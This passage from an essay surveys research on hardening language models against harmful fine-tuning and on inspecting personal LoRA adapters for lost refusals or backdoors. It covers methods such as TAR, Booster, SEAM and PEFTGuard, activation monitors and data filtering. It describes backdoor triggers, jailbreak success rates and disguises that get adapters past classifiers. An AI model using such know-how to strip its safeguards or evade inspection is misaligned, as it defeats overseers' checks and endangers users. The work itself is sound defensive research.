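| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Guessing would score 25 percent, so the attacks recovered rather little. The best of the four other methods in the main biosecurity comparison averaged 61.3 percent after attack. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to large language models, but their version was unstable until they capped its loss. With the cap, it still scored 50.6 percent after attack and kept less general knowledge than TAR.

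TAR lowered the biosecurity version's general knowledge score by 12.6 points, a loss that would affect every user of a shared model. About 7.6 of those points were lost in the preliminary stage, before any simulated attack. In one test, training the hardened model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its biosecurity score rose by only two points. This is some evidence that the model can still learn, though learning economics from a large body of text is not much like learning one person's habits from a few hundred messages.

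### Results on refusals

The refusal experiments were smaller, and the gains were modest. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks, each making ten passes over 541 conversations in which the assistant complied with harmful instructions. They then tested the model with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from a benchmark called HarmBench. The average success rate of these jailbreaks was 63.9 percent on the TAR model and 72.5 percent on the original with its ordinary refusal training. (The paper's running text puts TAR's figure at 61.7, but both of its tables have 63.9.)

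Before any tampering, TAR raised the jailbreak success rate from 14.7 to 31.4 percent and lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, from 8.1 to 6.3. This version therefore fails Rosati and colleagues' stability condition. If a phone maker used it, jailbreaks would succeed about twice as often for everyone. The benefit would be a reduction of less than nine points among people whose adapters had done as much damage as a deliberate attack.

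Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritize resistance to jailbreaks before tampering, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. That might help, and 100 rounds of training is not many. But methods that remove harmful information also did poorly on refusals.

### Attacks through LoRA

LoRA is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR resisted these methods unevenly. All of their simulated attacks changed every weight in the model, as did 24 of the 26 biosecurity attacks in the final tests, so the average of 35.2 percent mostly reflects a kind of training that no phone would use. The five attacks on refusals also changed every weight, so the paper does not test whether a LoRA adapter can strip the refusals from a TAR model, which is the case that matters most for personal adapters.

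TAR's designers suspect that such gaps are easy to close, and have one good example. An earlier version of TAR did badly against attacks that mixed phases of harmless and hazardous text, with biosecurity accuracy reaching 58.7 percent. After they added a similar 64-step attack to the simulations, accuracy under the mixed attacks reached only 29.7 percent, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. A developer could presumably add LoRA runs in the same way, though TAR resisted the mixed attacks only after its designers had thought of them.

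More recent work gives some reason for doubt. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which scales up the simulated attack. Against fine-tuning that moved from harmless to harmful data, PATCHER cut the average attack success rate from 44.5 to 30.8 percent. Against rank-32 LoRA attacks at the higher of two learning rates, it cut the success rate only from 67.5 to 61.0 percent. At the lower learning rate, these attacks hardly worked on either model, so the defence had little to prevent.

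### Booster and AntiDote

Running 64 steps of fine-tuning in every round is expensive. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step. Their method minimises

R(θ) + λ[H(θ) − H(θ′)]

where R is the loss on refusals, H is the loss on harmful answers and θ′ is the model after one small step of harmful training. The difference in brackets is how much the attacker gains from that step. Booster therefore doesn't need to make harmful answers very improbable. It looks for weights from which harmful training makes slow progress.

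In the tests, a customer sends a company a mostly harmless dataset that includes some harmful examples, and the company trains a rank-32 LoRA adapter on it. This is closer to personal adapters than TAR's tests are, because someone's message history might well contain a little harmful material. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples from a task of judging film reviews and varied the harmful share from zero to 20 percent. A classifier flagged an average of 10.9 percent of the Booster model's answers to harmful questions as harmful, compared with 33.6 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. The Booster model was also slightly more accurate on the reviews.

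The advantage shrank as the dataset grew. At 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, the rates were 50.9 percent for Booster and 75.3 percent for ordinary refusal training. The advantage nearly disappeared when the harmless data consisted of open-ended instructions and answers instead of film reviews, with rates of 36.7 and 40.7 percent. Personal messages seem more like the open-ended data. The settings also need care, because making the simulated step five times as large ruined the defence.

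*AntiDote* replaces simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, the kind of network that Augenstein and colleagues use to produce personal adapters. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train theirs to produce harmful adapters. It takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt and outputs a LoRA patch intended to make the model answer. Training alternates between teaching the hypernetwork to produce more damaging patches and teaching the defended model to prefer the safe answer even with a patch attached. In the second phase, the defended model also trains on ordinary tasks with the patch removed.

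Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models of 0.6 to 27 billion weights by fine-tuning them on data that was one-fifth harmful. With AntiDote, 5.1 to 9.8 percent of the models' answers were harmful, compared with 31.5 to 44.2 percent with ordinary safety training. Accuracy on the harmless part of the data was about the same or slightly better with AntiDote for nine of the models.

Of these methods, AntiDote comes closest to preparing a model for bad adapters. But its hypernetwork generates each patch in response to a harmful prompt, while a personal adapter comes from training on hundreds of unrelated records. A model could learn to withstand the kinds of patches this hypernetwork tends to generate and still be vulnerable to adapters that produce the same result in a different way.

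### Models that break when misused

When TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the attacked model's general knowledge was also low. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is up to the attacker. However, they warn that ordinary users would have to keep hazardous material out of their training data or risk getting a poor model.

Other researchers have made this side effect the goal. Harmful fine-tuning may remove the refusals from one of these self-destructing models, but it also ruins the model's general ability. This could make a hidden fault in a personal adapter obvious. Users may never find out that their assistant has stopped refusing harmful requests, but they will probably delete the adapter if the assistant starts talking nonsense. However, harmless training might also trigger the collapse.

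*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that makes training a model on harmful examples damage its other abilities. SEAM computes one gradient on harmful examples and another on harmless ones, then trains the model to push the cosine similarity between them towards −1, where they point in opposite directions. Each training step an attacker takes to improve harmful answers then makes the model worse at harmless tasks. SEAM also raises the initial loss on harmful answers, so the attacker has to take more of these damaging steps, and trains the model on refusals to keep the released version usable.

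In one test, Wang and colleagues used SEAM to harden Llama-2-7B with seven categories of harm from BeaverTails, then attacked it with the other seven. At a fairly high learning rate, the attack gave the undefended model a harm score of 79.2 percent and left its average on general benchmarks at 49.1. The SEAM model had a harm score of zero, but its benchmark average fell from 50.9 to 37.3. At the highest learning rate, its average fell to 26.6, which is close to guessing on some of the benchmarks.

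SEAM also worked when most of the training data was harmless. When one-fifth of the data was harmful, the harm score was 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the undefended model, and general ability hardly changed. So the model resisted the harmful data without collapsing, which is what a person whose history includes both harmless and harmful material would want.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harm score exceeds 10 percent while the benchmark average stays above 30. None of the attacks in their main set succeeded, including those that used LoRA. But in the test on unfamiliar categories, the attack with the lowest learning rate narrowly succeeded, with a harm score of 11.7 percent and a benchmark average of 49.7. At that rate, the training was too mild to trigger the defense.

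*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), short for self-degraded defense, trains a model on harmful questions paired with fluent answers to something else. A question about killing someone might be paired with instructions for making coffee. Harmful fine-tuning has to make these answers less likely. Since they are also examples of good general writing, suppressing them should damage the model's ability to follow any instruction.

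Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of damage is possible in a highly simplified mathematical model, if the original AI model has more features useful for general tasks, and fewer misleading ones, than the model the attack is moving towards. The theorem doesn't show that real training meets these conditions. In their experiments, harmful fine-tuning greatly reduced general ability and harmless fine-tuning preserved it. A phone maker might still be reluctant to use SDD, because a coffee recipe is a worse reply than a clear refusal, especially when the person asking is in distress.

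Yi and colleagues proposed CTRAP as an alternative to selective removal. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) explains that CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, then trains the model so that after this step it answers ordinary conversation with only a fixed error token. The single simulated step resembles Booster's, but Booster is meant to keep the altered model safe, while CTRAP is meant to make it useless. Zloczower and colleagues also tested Booster, SDD and CTRAP against longer attacks, and all three became less effective.

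### The value of raising the cost

Before TAR, some researchers thought tamper resistance might be impossible for large language models. Mazeika, one of the paper's lead authors, said in a talk on the work that it was "crazy and surprising" that the method worked at that scale (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). The biosecurity results are good evidence that a developer can make some fine-tuning attacks much harder, although doing so reduces the model's general knowledge.

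These methods can be useful without being unbreakable. Henderson and colleagues want harmful adaptation to require more data, computing power and skill, and they see self-destructing models as one layer of defense among several. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise call tamper resistance a supplement to other measures and expect attackers to get around it eventually. Attackers can also switch to an unhardened model, which limits how much harder any single developer can make misuse.

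These limits matter much less for accidents. A person whose phone retrains an adapter overnight isn't trying out learning rates or looking for an easier model to corrupt. The phone maker also chooses the adapter's rank, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, so it could simulate almost exactly the procedure its customers' phones will run. That is a far narrower problem than the one TAR addresses, where the attacker picks the settings. The extra training time is also easier to justify. Hardening with Booster took about three and a half times as long as ordinary refusal training, but Huang and colleagues point out that the developer has to do this only once, and the same model can then serve for millions of fine-tuning runs.

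## The case for inspecting the adapters

To harden a base model, a developer has to guess how people will train it later. TAR withstood attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous text only after its designers added similar attacks to the simulations. An inspector examines the adapter after training is over. The file is small and contains everything that changed, and the inspector can run the model with and without it. The length of training matters little, because anyone with the adapter can attach it, ask a hundred harmful questions and count the refusals.

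Researchers inspect fine-tuned models to find out whether hardening works. The harm scores for RepNoise and Booster came from fine-tuning a model, asking it questions and grading its answers. A phone maker that hardens its base model can run such tests on adapters it trains itself, but unless it also inspects its customers' adapters, it won't learn how well the hardening works on those.

Most published work on checking adapters is about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a rare word or an odd phrase. The usual worry is an adapter that a stranger has uploaded to a public hub such as Hugging Face. An adapter that only removes the model's refusals should be easier to catch, since its effect shows without a trigger. But the models in these studies were trained on public or synthetic datasets, so the error rates may not carry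 over to adapters trained on one person's messages.

### Classifiers that read the weights

An inspector can train a classifier on hundreds of adapters, some clean and some with backdoors, to distinguish the two kinds by their weights alone. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 adapters for this purpose in *PEFTGuard*. Their program multiplies B and A to get the full correction for two matrices in every layer, stacks these corrections into one large block of numbers and passes it to a small neural network, which labels the adapter clean or backdoored. Since BA has the same dimensions whatever the rank, one classifier can handle adapters of different ranks.

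When the test adapters had the same kind of backdoor as the training ones, accuracy was 98 to 100 percent in the main tests, which covered seven base models and five forms of LoRA. Training on a hundred adapters was enough to reach 97 percent accuracy.

The classifier was often useless on unfamiliar backdoors. Sun and colleagues trained it on backdoors made with one of four methods and tested it on backdoors made with the other three. In eleven of the twelve pairings, accuracy was between 50 and 64 percent, where guessing would give 50. When they trained on three methods at once and merged several classifiers into one, accuracy on the fourth method rose to between 90 and 95 percent. A developer with a varied collection of bad adapters might catch some new kinds too.

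The classifier can also fail when the type of adapter changes. Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of zero on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, which means it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

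A much smaller set of numbers can be enough. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction in the input (v) and pushes the output in another direction (u), with strength σ. A backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so training tends to concentrate it in a few strong components. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) measures this concentration with five statistics, including the strongest component's share of the total and how evenly the rest is spread. Calculating them for four matrices in one layer gives 20 numbers per adapter, which a simple classifier uses to decide whether the adapter has a backdoor.

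The classifier made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in each of three model families. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the backdoored test adapters had the same two types of trigger as those among the 500 labelled adapters used to set up each classifier, and the clean ones were trained on some of the same datasets. Each model family also needed its own classifier.

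Weight statistics that detect backdoored adapters on one model don't always work on another. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a statistic that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its AUC fell to 0.65 because the random seed affected the weights more than the backdoor did.

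Unlike Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, Sun and colleagues tested adapters built to look harmless. Some of the disguises failed completely, while others got every backdoored adapter past the classifier. Sun and colleagues conclude that a successful disguise badly damages the adapter, but their own results only partly support this. With one of the disguises that always worked, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97 percent and the backdoor still fired 46 percent of the time on average, which would be enough for many attackers.

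### Monitoring the main directions of a change

Classifiers need labelled examples of bad adapters, but the monitoring method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) does not. It takes the 20 strongest output directions of the weight change from each of two matrices in every layer, assuming that these correspond to what the fine-tuning taught. It runs the adapted model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest values for how closely the activations align with each direction. While the model is in use, it flags any conversation that falls outside a recorded range. A trigger tends to produce an extreme value, so the method can catch a backdoor the first time anyone uses it.

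The monitor was tested on 55 models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Only five of these were LoRA models. The monitor caught every triggered answer in four of the five and 67 percent in the other. The lower rate is probably because the ordinary conversations already contained some of that model's trigger words. For the fully fine-tuned models, average detection was 93 to 100 percent. The monitor flagged fewer than 1 percent of ordinary conversations overall, and at most 0.42 percent with the LoRA models. At 0.42 percent, someone who makes 50 requests a day would get a false alarm about every five days.

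The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations, because a harmless conversation sets off an alarm only if it breaks the record high or low in some direction. If n similar conversations arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of holding the record high in any one direction and the same chance of holding the record low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n.

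A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this guarantee reaches 1 percent only after about 256,000 conversations. The actual rate could be far lower, since one strange conversation can break several records at once. Still, someone who makes 50 requests a day would need about 14 years to supply that many, so the phone maker would have to provide the ordinary conversations. A user who writes unusually might then set off more alarms.

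The backdoored models came from published collections or standard training methods, not from attackers trying to evade the monitor. It's also unclear how well the monitor would work on an adapter that no longer refuses any request, since no trigger would separate ordinary use from misuse.

### Putting the change into words

A verdict of "suspicious" doesn't help anyone decide what to do about an adapter. Several recent methods try to describe what it has learned.

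In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a second adapter to make a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these by asking the model what topic it had learned about and rewarding the right answer. Then they attached it to the remaining 100.

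For a model of four billion weights, the descriptions averaged 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy. Asking the model without the describing adapter scored 1.2, and asking it 20 ordinary questions scored 1.4. The describing adapter also worked on kinds of trigger that weren't in its training data. But it never recovered the secret code itself in 100 attempts on each of five models, and a describing adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on adapters that had learned a news story. Every test adapter had something to find, so the scores don't show how often the method would report a fault in a clean adapter.

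Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They run both versions on 10,000 samples of random web text and average the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This average contains traces of the training subject, even though the web text is unrelated to it. They translate the difference into the words it most resembles. They also add an exaggerated version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text, which makes the output drift towards the training material. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, starts producing baking manuals.

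An LLM agent with these clues and five questions worked out the broad aim of the training for 91 percent of 33 fine-tuned models. The best agent that could only chat with the models asked 50 questions and succeeded for 39 percent. However, the traces mostly disappeared when the training data included enough unrelated text, and ordinary chat training left few or none. A personal adapter trained only on a user's film reviews might therefore leave a clear trace, while one trained on years of assorted messages might not.

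These methods describe a change without judging whether the fine-tuning was meant to produce it. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, adds that step. A script summarizes the weight change in one page that lists the words it affects most. GPT-6 Astra compares the page with a short brief on what the fine-tuning should have done, then judges whether the model does anything else that affects security. The test model wrote code for web requests, and its backdoor sent some of those requests to the wrong address.

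Astra caught 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with backdoors and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Half the page was blank for these adapters because it depends on a part of the model that they didn't change. Bulut did not test backdoors designed to evade the method.

It's hard to know what a brief for a personal adapter would contain. The obvious one is "learn this person's habits and change nothing else", but a habit can look a lot like a backdoor. Someone may switch languages whenever they write to their mother, or sign off with a nickname in messages to one friend. As far as Bulut knows, the clean models in earlier detection studies had no harmless rules this narrow, so the false-alarm rates those studies reported could be too low for personal adapters.

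### Running the adapted model

Testing behaviour is the simplest form of inspection and depends least on how the training went. The inspector loads the base model with the adapter, sends a fixed set of requests and compares the answers with those of the base model alone.

A short test can detect a large loss of refusals. Suppose the base model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and the adapted model refuses 70. That gap of 25 is about five times the expected random error, so it's almost certainly real. A fall from 95 to 92 could easily be chance, and detecting a change that small would take thousands of requests. But a small loss of refusals is also less dangerous, so a test of this size catches the cases that matter most.

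Backdoors are harder to find this way because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Lelle put a fixed set of phrases in front of test inputs and looked for phrases that changed the model's answers unusually often. On 34 adapters, the AUC was 1.000 when some phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, the AUC was about 0.92, and the test still caught 83 to 87 percent of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. Unlike the weight statistic, the test worked on a larger model and on another model family without adjustment.

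Sometimes the tester doesn't need the trigger. Bulut had the original and the fine-tuned model each read six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, while a program listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely at each point. Astra then read this list instead of the page about the weights. It caught 41 of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters that it had missed before, and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean ones. The method worked because the backdoor also affected ordinary behaviour. Even without the trigger, the model gave the wrong address a higher probability than it should have.

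The same comparison might work for refusals. A phone could feed both models a harmful request followed by a standard refusal, and measure how much less probable the refusal had become. The model wouldn't have to write an answer, and no second model would have to grade one. A fixed set of requests protects less against someone who knows what is in it, so a phone maker would want to change the requests from time to time.

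### Filtering the training data

Filtering happens before there is an adapter to inspect. A classifier scores each record in the user's history, the program drops those that score above a threshold, and the phone trains on the rest. The phone already has to read the records to train on them, so filtering them there exposes no additional data.

Filters can keep obviously harmful examples out of an adapter's training data, but they check records one at a time. Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, and a filter for harmful records would let all of that data through. If the threshold for removing a record is low, a crime writer might lose most of their drafts and end up with an assistant that has learned very little about them.

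Even full access to the training data doesn't guarantee detection. Bulut cites a 2025 study by Egler, Schulman and Carlini, in which an LLM agent could read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. At a threshold that gave 1 percent false alarms on five harmless fine-tuned models, the agent raised an alarm in 56 percent of its audits of eight malicious ones. Those attacks were deliberate, and an accidental fault may be easier to spot because nobody has tried to hide it.

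### Ten million adapters

A check that looks accurate in a study can overwhelm a company with false alarms when the company runs it on every user's adapter. With ten million adapters, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent flags about 100,000 harmless ones. If one adapter in a thousand is dangerous and the check catches 90 percent of those, it finds 9,000 dangerous adapters among about 109,000 flagged, so only about one flag in twelve is right. If only ten of the ten million are dangerous, almost every flag is wrong.

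Few of the studies tested enough clean models to show that their false-alarm rate is as low as 1 percent. The table applies some of their results to ten million harmless adapters. The last column uses the highest false-alarm rate consistent with each test result at 95 percent confidence.

| Check | Clean models flagged | False alarms at the measured rate | False alarms at the highest plausible rate |
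|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, 20 statistics (each model family) | 0 of 50 | 0 | 580,000 |
| Bulut, page about the weights (full fine-tuning) | 7 of 320 | 219,000 | 407,000 |
| Bulut, comparison of outputs (LoRA) | 1 of 48 | 208,000 | 950,000 |

Retraining makes the problem of false alarms worse. If a phone updates its adapter every week and each version has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 41 percent of users will have at least one in a year. The errors probably aren't independent, since successive adapters learn from much the same history. If so, fewer people would get false alarms, but those who did would get them repeatedly.

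How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an adapter is flagged. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 flagged adapters, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or eight people working full time for a year. Strangers would also be looking through private files. But an adapter is easy to remove, so the phone could go back to last week's version, or to the plain base model, without telling anyone. A user whose adapter was wrongly flagged would then lose a little personalisation.

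The phone could also start with a check that takes little compute and run a second check only on adapters that fail the first. If the second check also had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first's, 100,000 false alarms would fall to 1,000. The drawback is that the phone would miss any dangerous adapter that passed either check.

The amount of computing required is less of a problem than it might seem. Astra took about 12 seconds and 8,500 input tokens for a typical review in Bulut's study, so ten million reviews would use 85 billion input tokens. That's a lot of computing, but most of the other checks need far less. Comparing outputs takes only 12 passes through a model before anyone reads the results, while Geyko and colleagues' iPhone took 1,215 training steps to learn from 405 reviews.

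### Privacy, and adapters that never leave the phone

On-device training is meant to keep a person's data private, and uploading the adapter for inspection would undo much of that. Goel and colleagues show that an adapter's weights can reveal what it was trained on. In their second experiment, they trained each adapter on 100 invented news stories about a single event. The describing adapter could produce a headline for the event without seeing any of the stories, and scored 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy. A similar method might reveal an illness or a divorce from a personal adapter, and handing one over becomes less private as inspectors get better at reading them.

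The best reply is to run the check on the phone, which already has the base model, the adapter and the user's records. It can do any of the three forms of inspection there and send nothing back. An intermediate option is to send a summary. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier needs only 20 numbers, compared with several million in a typical adapter. Those numbers would presumably reveal much less about a user, though someone would have to measure how much less.

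A phone maker that never sees the adapter has to trust the phone's report that the adapter passed the check. Cryptographic or hardware proof that the check ran could solve this. Putting the same classifier on every phone also gives attackers a copy to practise on. When Sun and colleagues tested disguises against their classifier, they assumed the attacker had a close copy of it, and some of the disguises worked.

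Neither problem arises when the user and the inspector want the same thing. Users have no reason to fake the result if their adapter lost its refusals by accident, or if an attacker planted text in their message history by email. Users in the second group probably want the check to work. On-device inspection is much weaker against users who set out to remove safeguards, because they can train with other software and skip the check. Hardening has the advantage against these users because it comes with the weights.

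### Faults that nobody built the check for

An inspector sometimes needs to foresee how an adapter was made. This matters least for behavioural tests of lost refusals, where the cause doesn't affect the result. Classifiers of weights depend heavily on the examples they learned from, as the PEFTGuard results on unfamiliar backdoors show. Bulut designed the page about the weights around one backdoor, and it worked less well on others. Astra flagged 11 of 16 models that sent requests to a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character. It caught only 2 of 16 models with further harmful changes proposed by a different LLM.

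More general inspectors have their own difficulties. Bulut also describes a 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, in which LLM agents could read a model's weights and run it. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent of 114 models with planted backdoors, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent. Astra flagged only one of 103 unaltered models, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 and never cleared any model as safe.

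Hardening has blind spots too, and a developer can't easily fix them after release. An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights, so releasing a newly hardened base model generally means retraining everyone's adapter. A check is separate from the model, so changing it doesn't require retraining adapters. If researchers discover a new kind of fault, the phone maker can add test requests or retrain its classifier, then send out the update and have phones re-examine their existing adapters.

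## The case for treating hardening as one layer

Inspection fails when users train adapters with software that skips the check, and hardening is difficult to repair once a model is in use. Many researchers who study tamper resistance therefore want to combine it with other measures. Most of them write about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and share. The developer of such a model can't see what people do with it, much like a company whose phones train adapters in private.

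Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, start from the premise that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Hardening can only make this take more work, and perhaps not much more. In outside tests of hardened models, the best safeguards have lasted several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, and even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues still want better hardening, because a safeguard that is weak alone can be useful alongside others.

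### The other layers

Proponents of a layered approach would add four measures to hardening. Before training, the developer removes dangerous material from the data. Before release, it attacks its own model to find out what the model can do without its safeguards. It then releases the model in stages, starting with a small group, so that it can change its plans before a wider release. Afterwards, researchers trace modified copies, using watermarks hidden in the weights or statistical tests that identify which base model a copy came from.

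Tracing works on models that people publish, so it can't help with an adapter that never leaves a phone. Staged release could help a lot, because a phone maker could first offer personalisation to volunteers who agree to have their adapters tested. If it tested 3,000 adapters and none had lost its refusals, the true failure rate would very probably be below one in a thousand. The company could then leave everyone else's adapters uninspected and still have some idea of how many faults to expect. Even so, a rate close to one in a thousand would mean about 10,000 faulty adapters among ten million, and the volunteers probably wouldn't include anyone who removes safeguards on purpose.

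Layers help most when they fail in different cases. Suppose hardening stops 60 of every 100 dangerous adapters, and a check used alone would also catch 60. If the two fail independently, 16 adapters get past both. But if the check tends to miss the same adapters that defeat the hardening, the number could be close to 40.

Few developers have reported using these layers. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. It mentioned removing unsafe data for six models, testing under tampering for one, and tamper-resistant training for none. Developers may do more than they report, but hardened base models still seem to exist mainly in research. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and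 April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards it proposes, and most met none.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from learning it. Their target was the kind of biological knowledge that the WMDP questions test, and their full filtering pipeline works as follows:

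1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and lists their key terms.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training set, which is true of about 92 percent of them.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads each remaining document and estimates how likely it is to contain hazardous material.
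4. The program discards documents that score above a threshold, and the developer trains the model from scratch on the rest.

The word search needs little computing, and the classifier runs on so few documents that it used only 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set and 9 percent of a smaller set used at the end. A weaker version used the classifier only on this smaller set and discarded 5 percent of it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

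The WMDP biology questions are an imperfect test of what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

To test tamper resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents themselves. Each attack made two passes over the documents, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four attacks changed every weight, and the other two trained LoRA adapters. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

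In a test closer to personal use, O'Brien and colleagues ran the same procedure on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, but it didn't change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. These runs were also far longer than a training run on a phone would be. Three passes over a history of 1,000 records of 500 tokens each come to 1.5 million tokens, about half a percent of the tokens in the attack.

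An attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They suspect that good training data will be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An ordinary user's message history contains no such data. So if the base model never learned a dangerous fact, a phone maker could reasonably leave adapters uninspected and accept the risk that one of them will add it.

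### How far filtering can be trusted

Later work suggests filtering can be more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page of history could stay in the training set without its one sentence about a disease. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

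Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results are less encouraging for document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much text as an unlearned model, while the best token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as the unlearned model. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether an attack could recover specific hazardous knowledge, whereas Rathi and Radford tested for a broad improvement in predicting medical text. The studies also differ in subject, unlearning method and measure of success, so it's hard to tell how large an advantage a phone maker should expect.

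*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which is training that pushes the model away from the unwanted subject throughout pretraining. In a model of 113 million weights, the combination balanced blocking medical knowledge and preserving general ability better than suppression alone. The largest model in the study had about a billion weights, and larger models might have room to learn the subject despite the suppression.

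Filtering training data has also failed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a genetic sequence model whose developers excluded hazardous data from its training. Even without fine-tuning, a simple probe of its activations could predict virulence and the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A sequence model may be able to infer such properties from related organisms, but a language model is less likely to infer a laboratory protocol it has never read. Stronger reasoning could make this easier.

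### Why filtering doesn't protect refusals

Filtering can keep rare facts out of a model, but most harmful requests don't depend on such facts. A model that complies with harmful requests needs only general knowledge to write a cruel message to a classmate.

O'Brien and colleagues found evidence of this limit in models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, and not for propensities such as toxicity or a readiness to comply. Examples of bad behaviour may even help a model learn to recognise and avoid it. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results for unlearning, which has also worked better on hazardous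 facts than on refusals.

A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, the best token-filtered model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But these refusals came from ordinary fine-tuning, so an adapter could presumably remove them in the same way.

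### When the prompt contains the missing facts

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked models each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, so one layer covered another's weakness. But fine-tuning the model and then giving it the abstract defeated every defence they tried, including the combination.

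They also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping this would be harder to correct than ignorance. It brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions.

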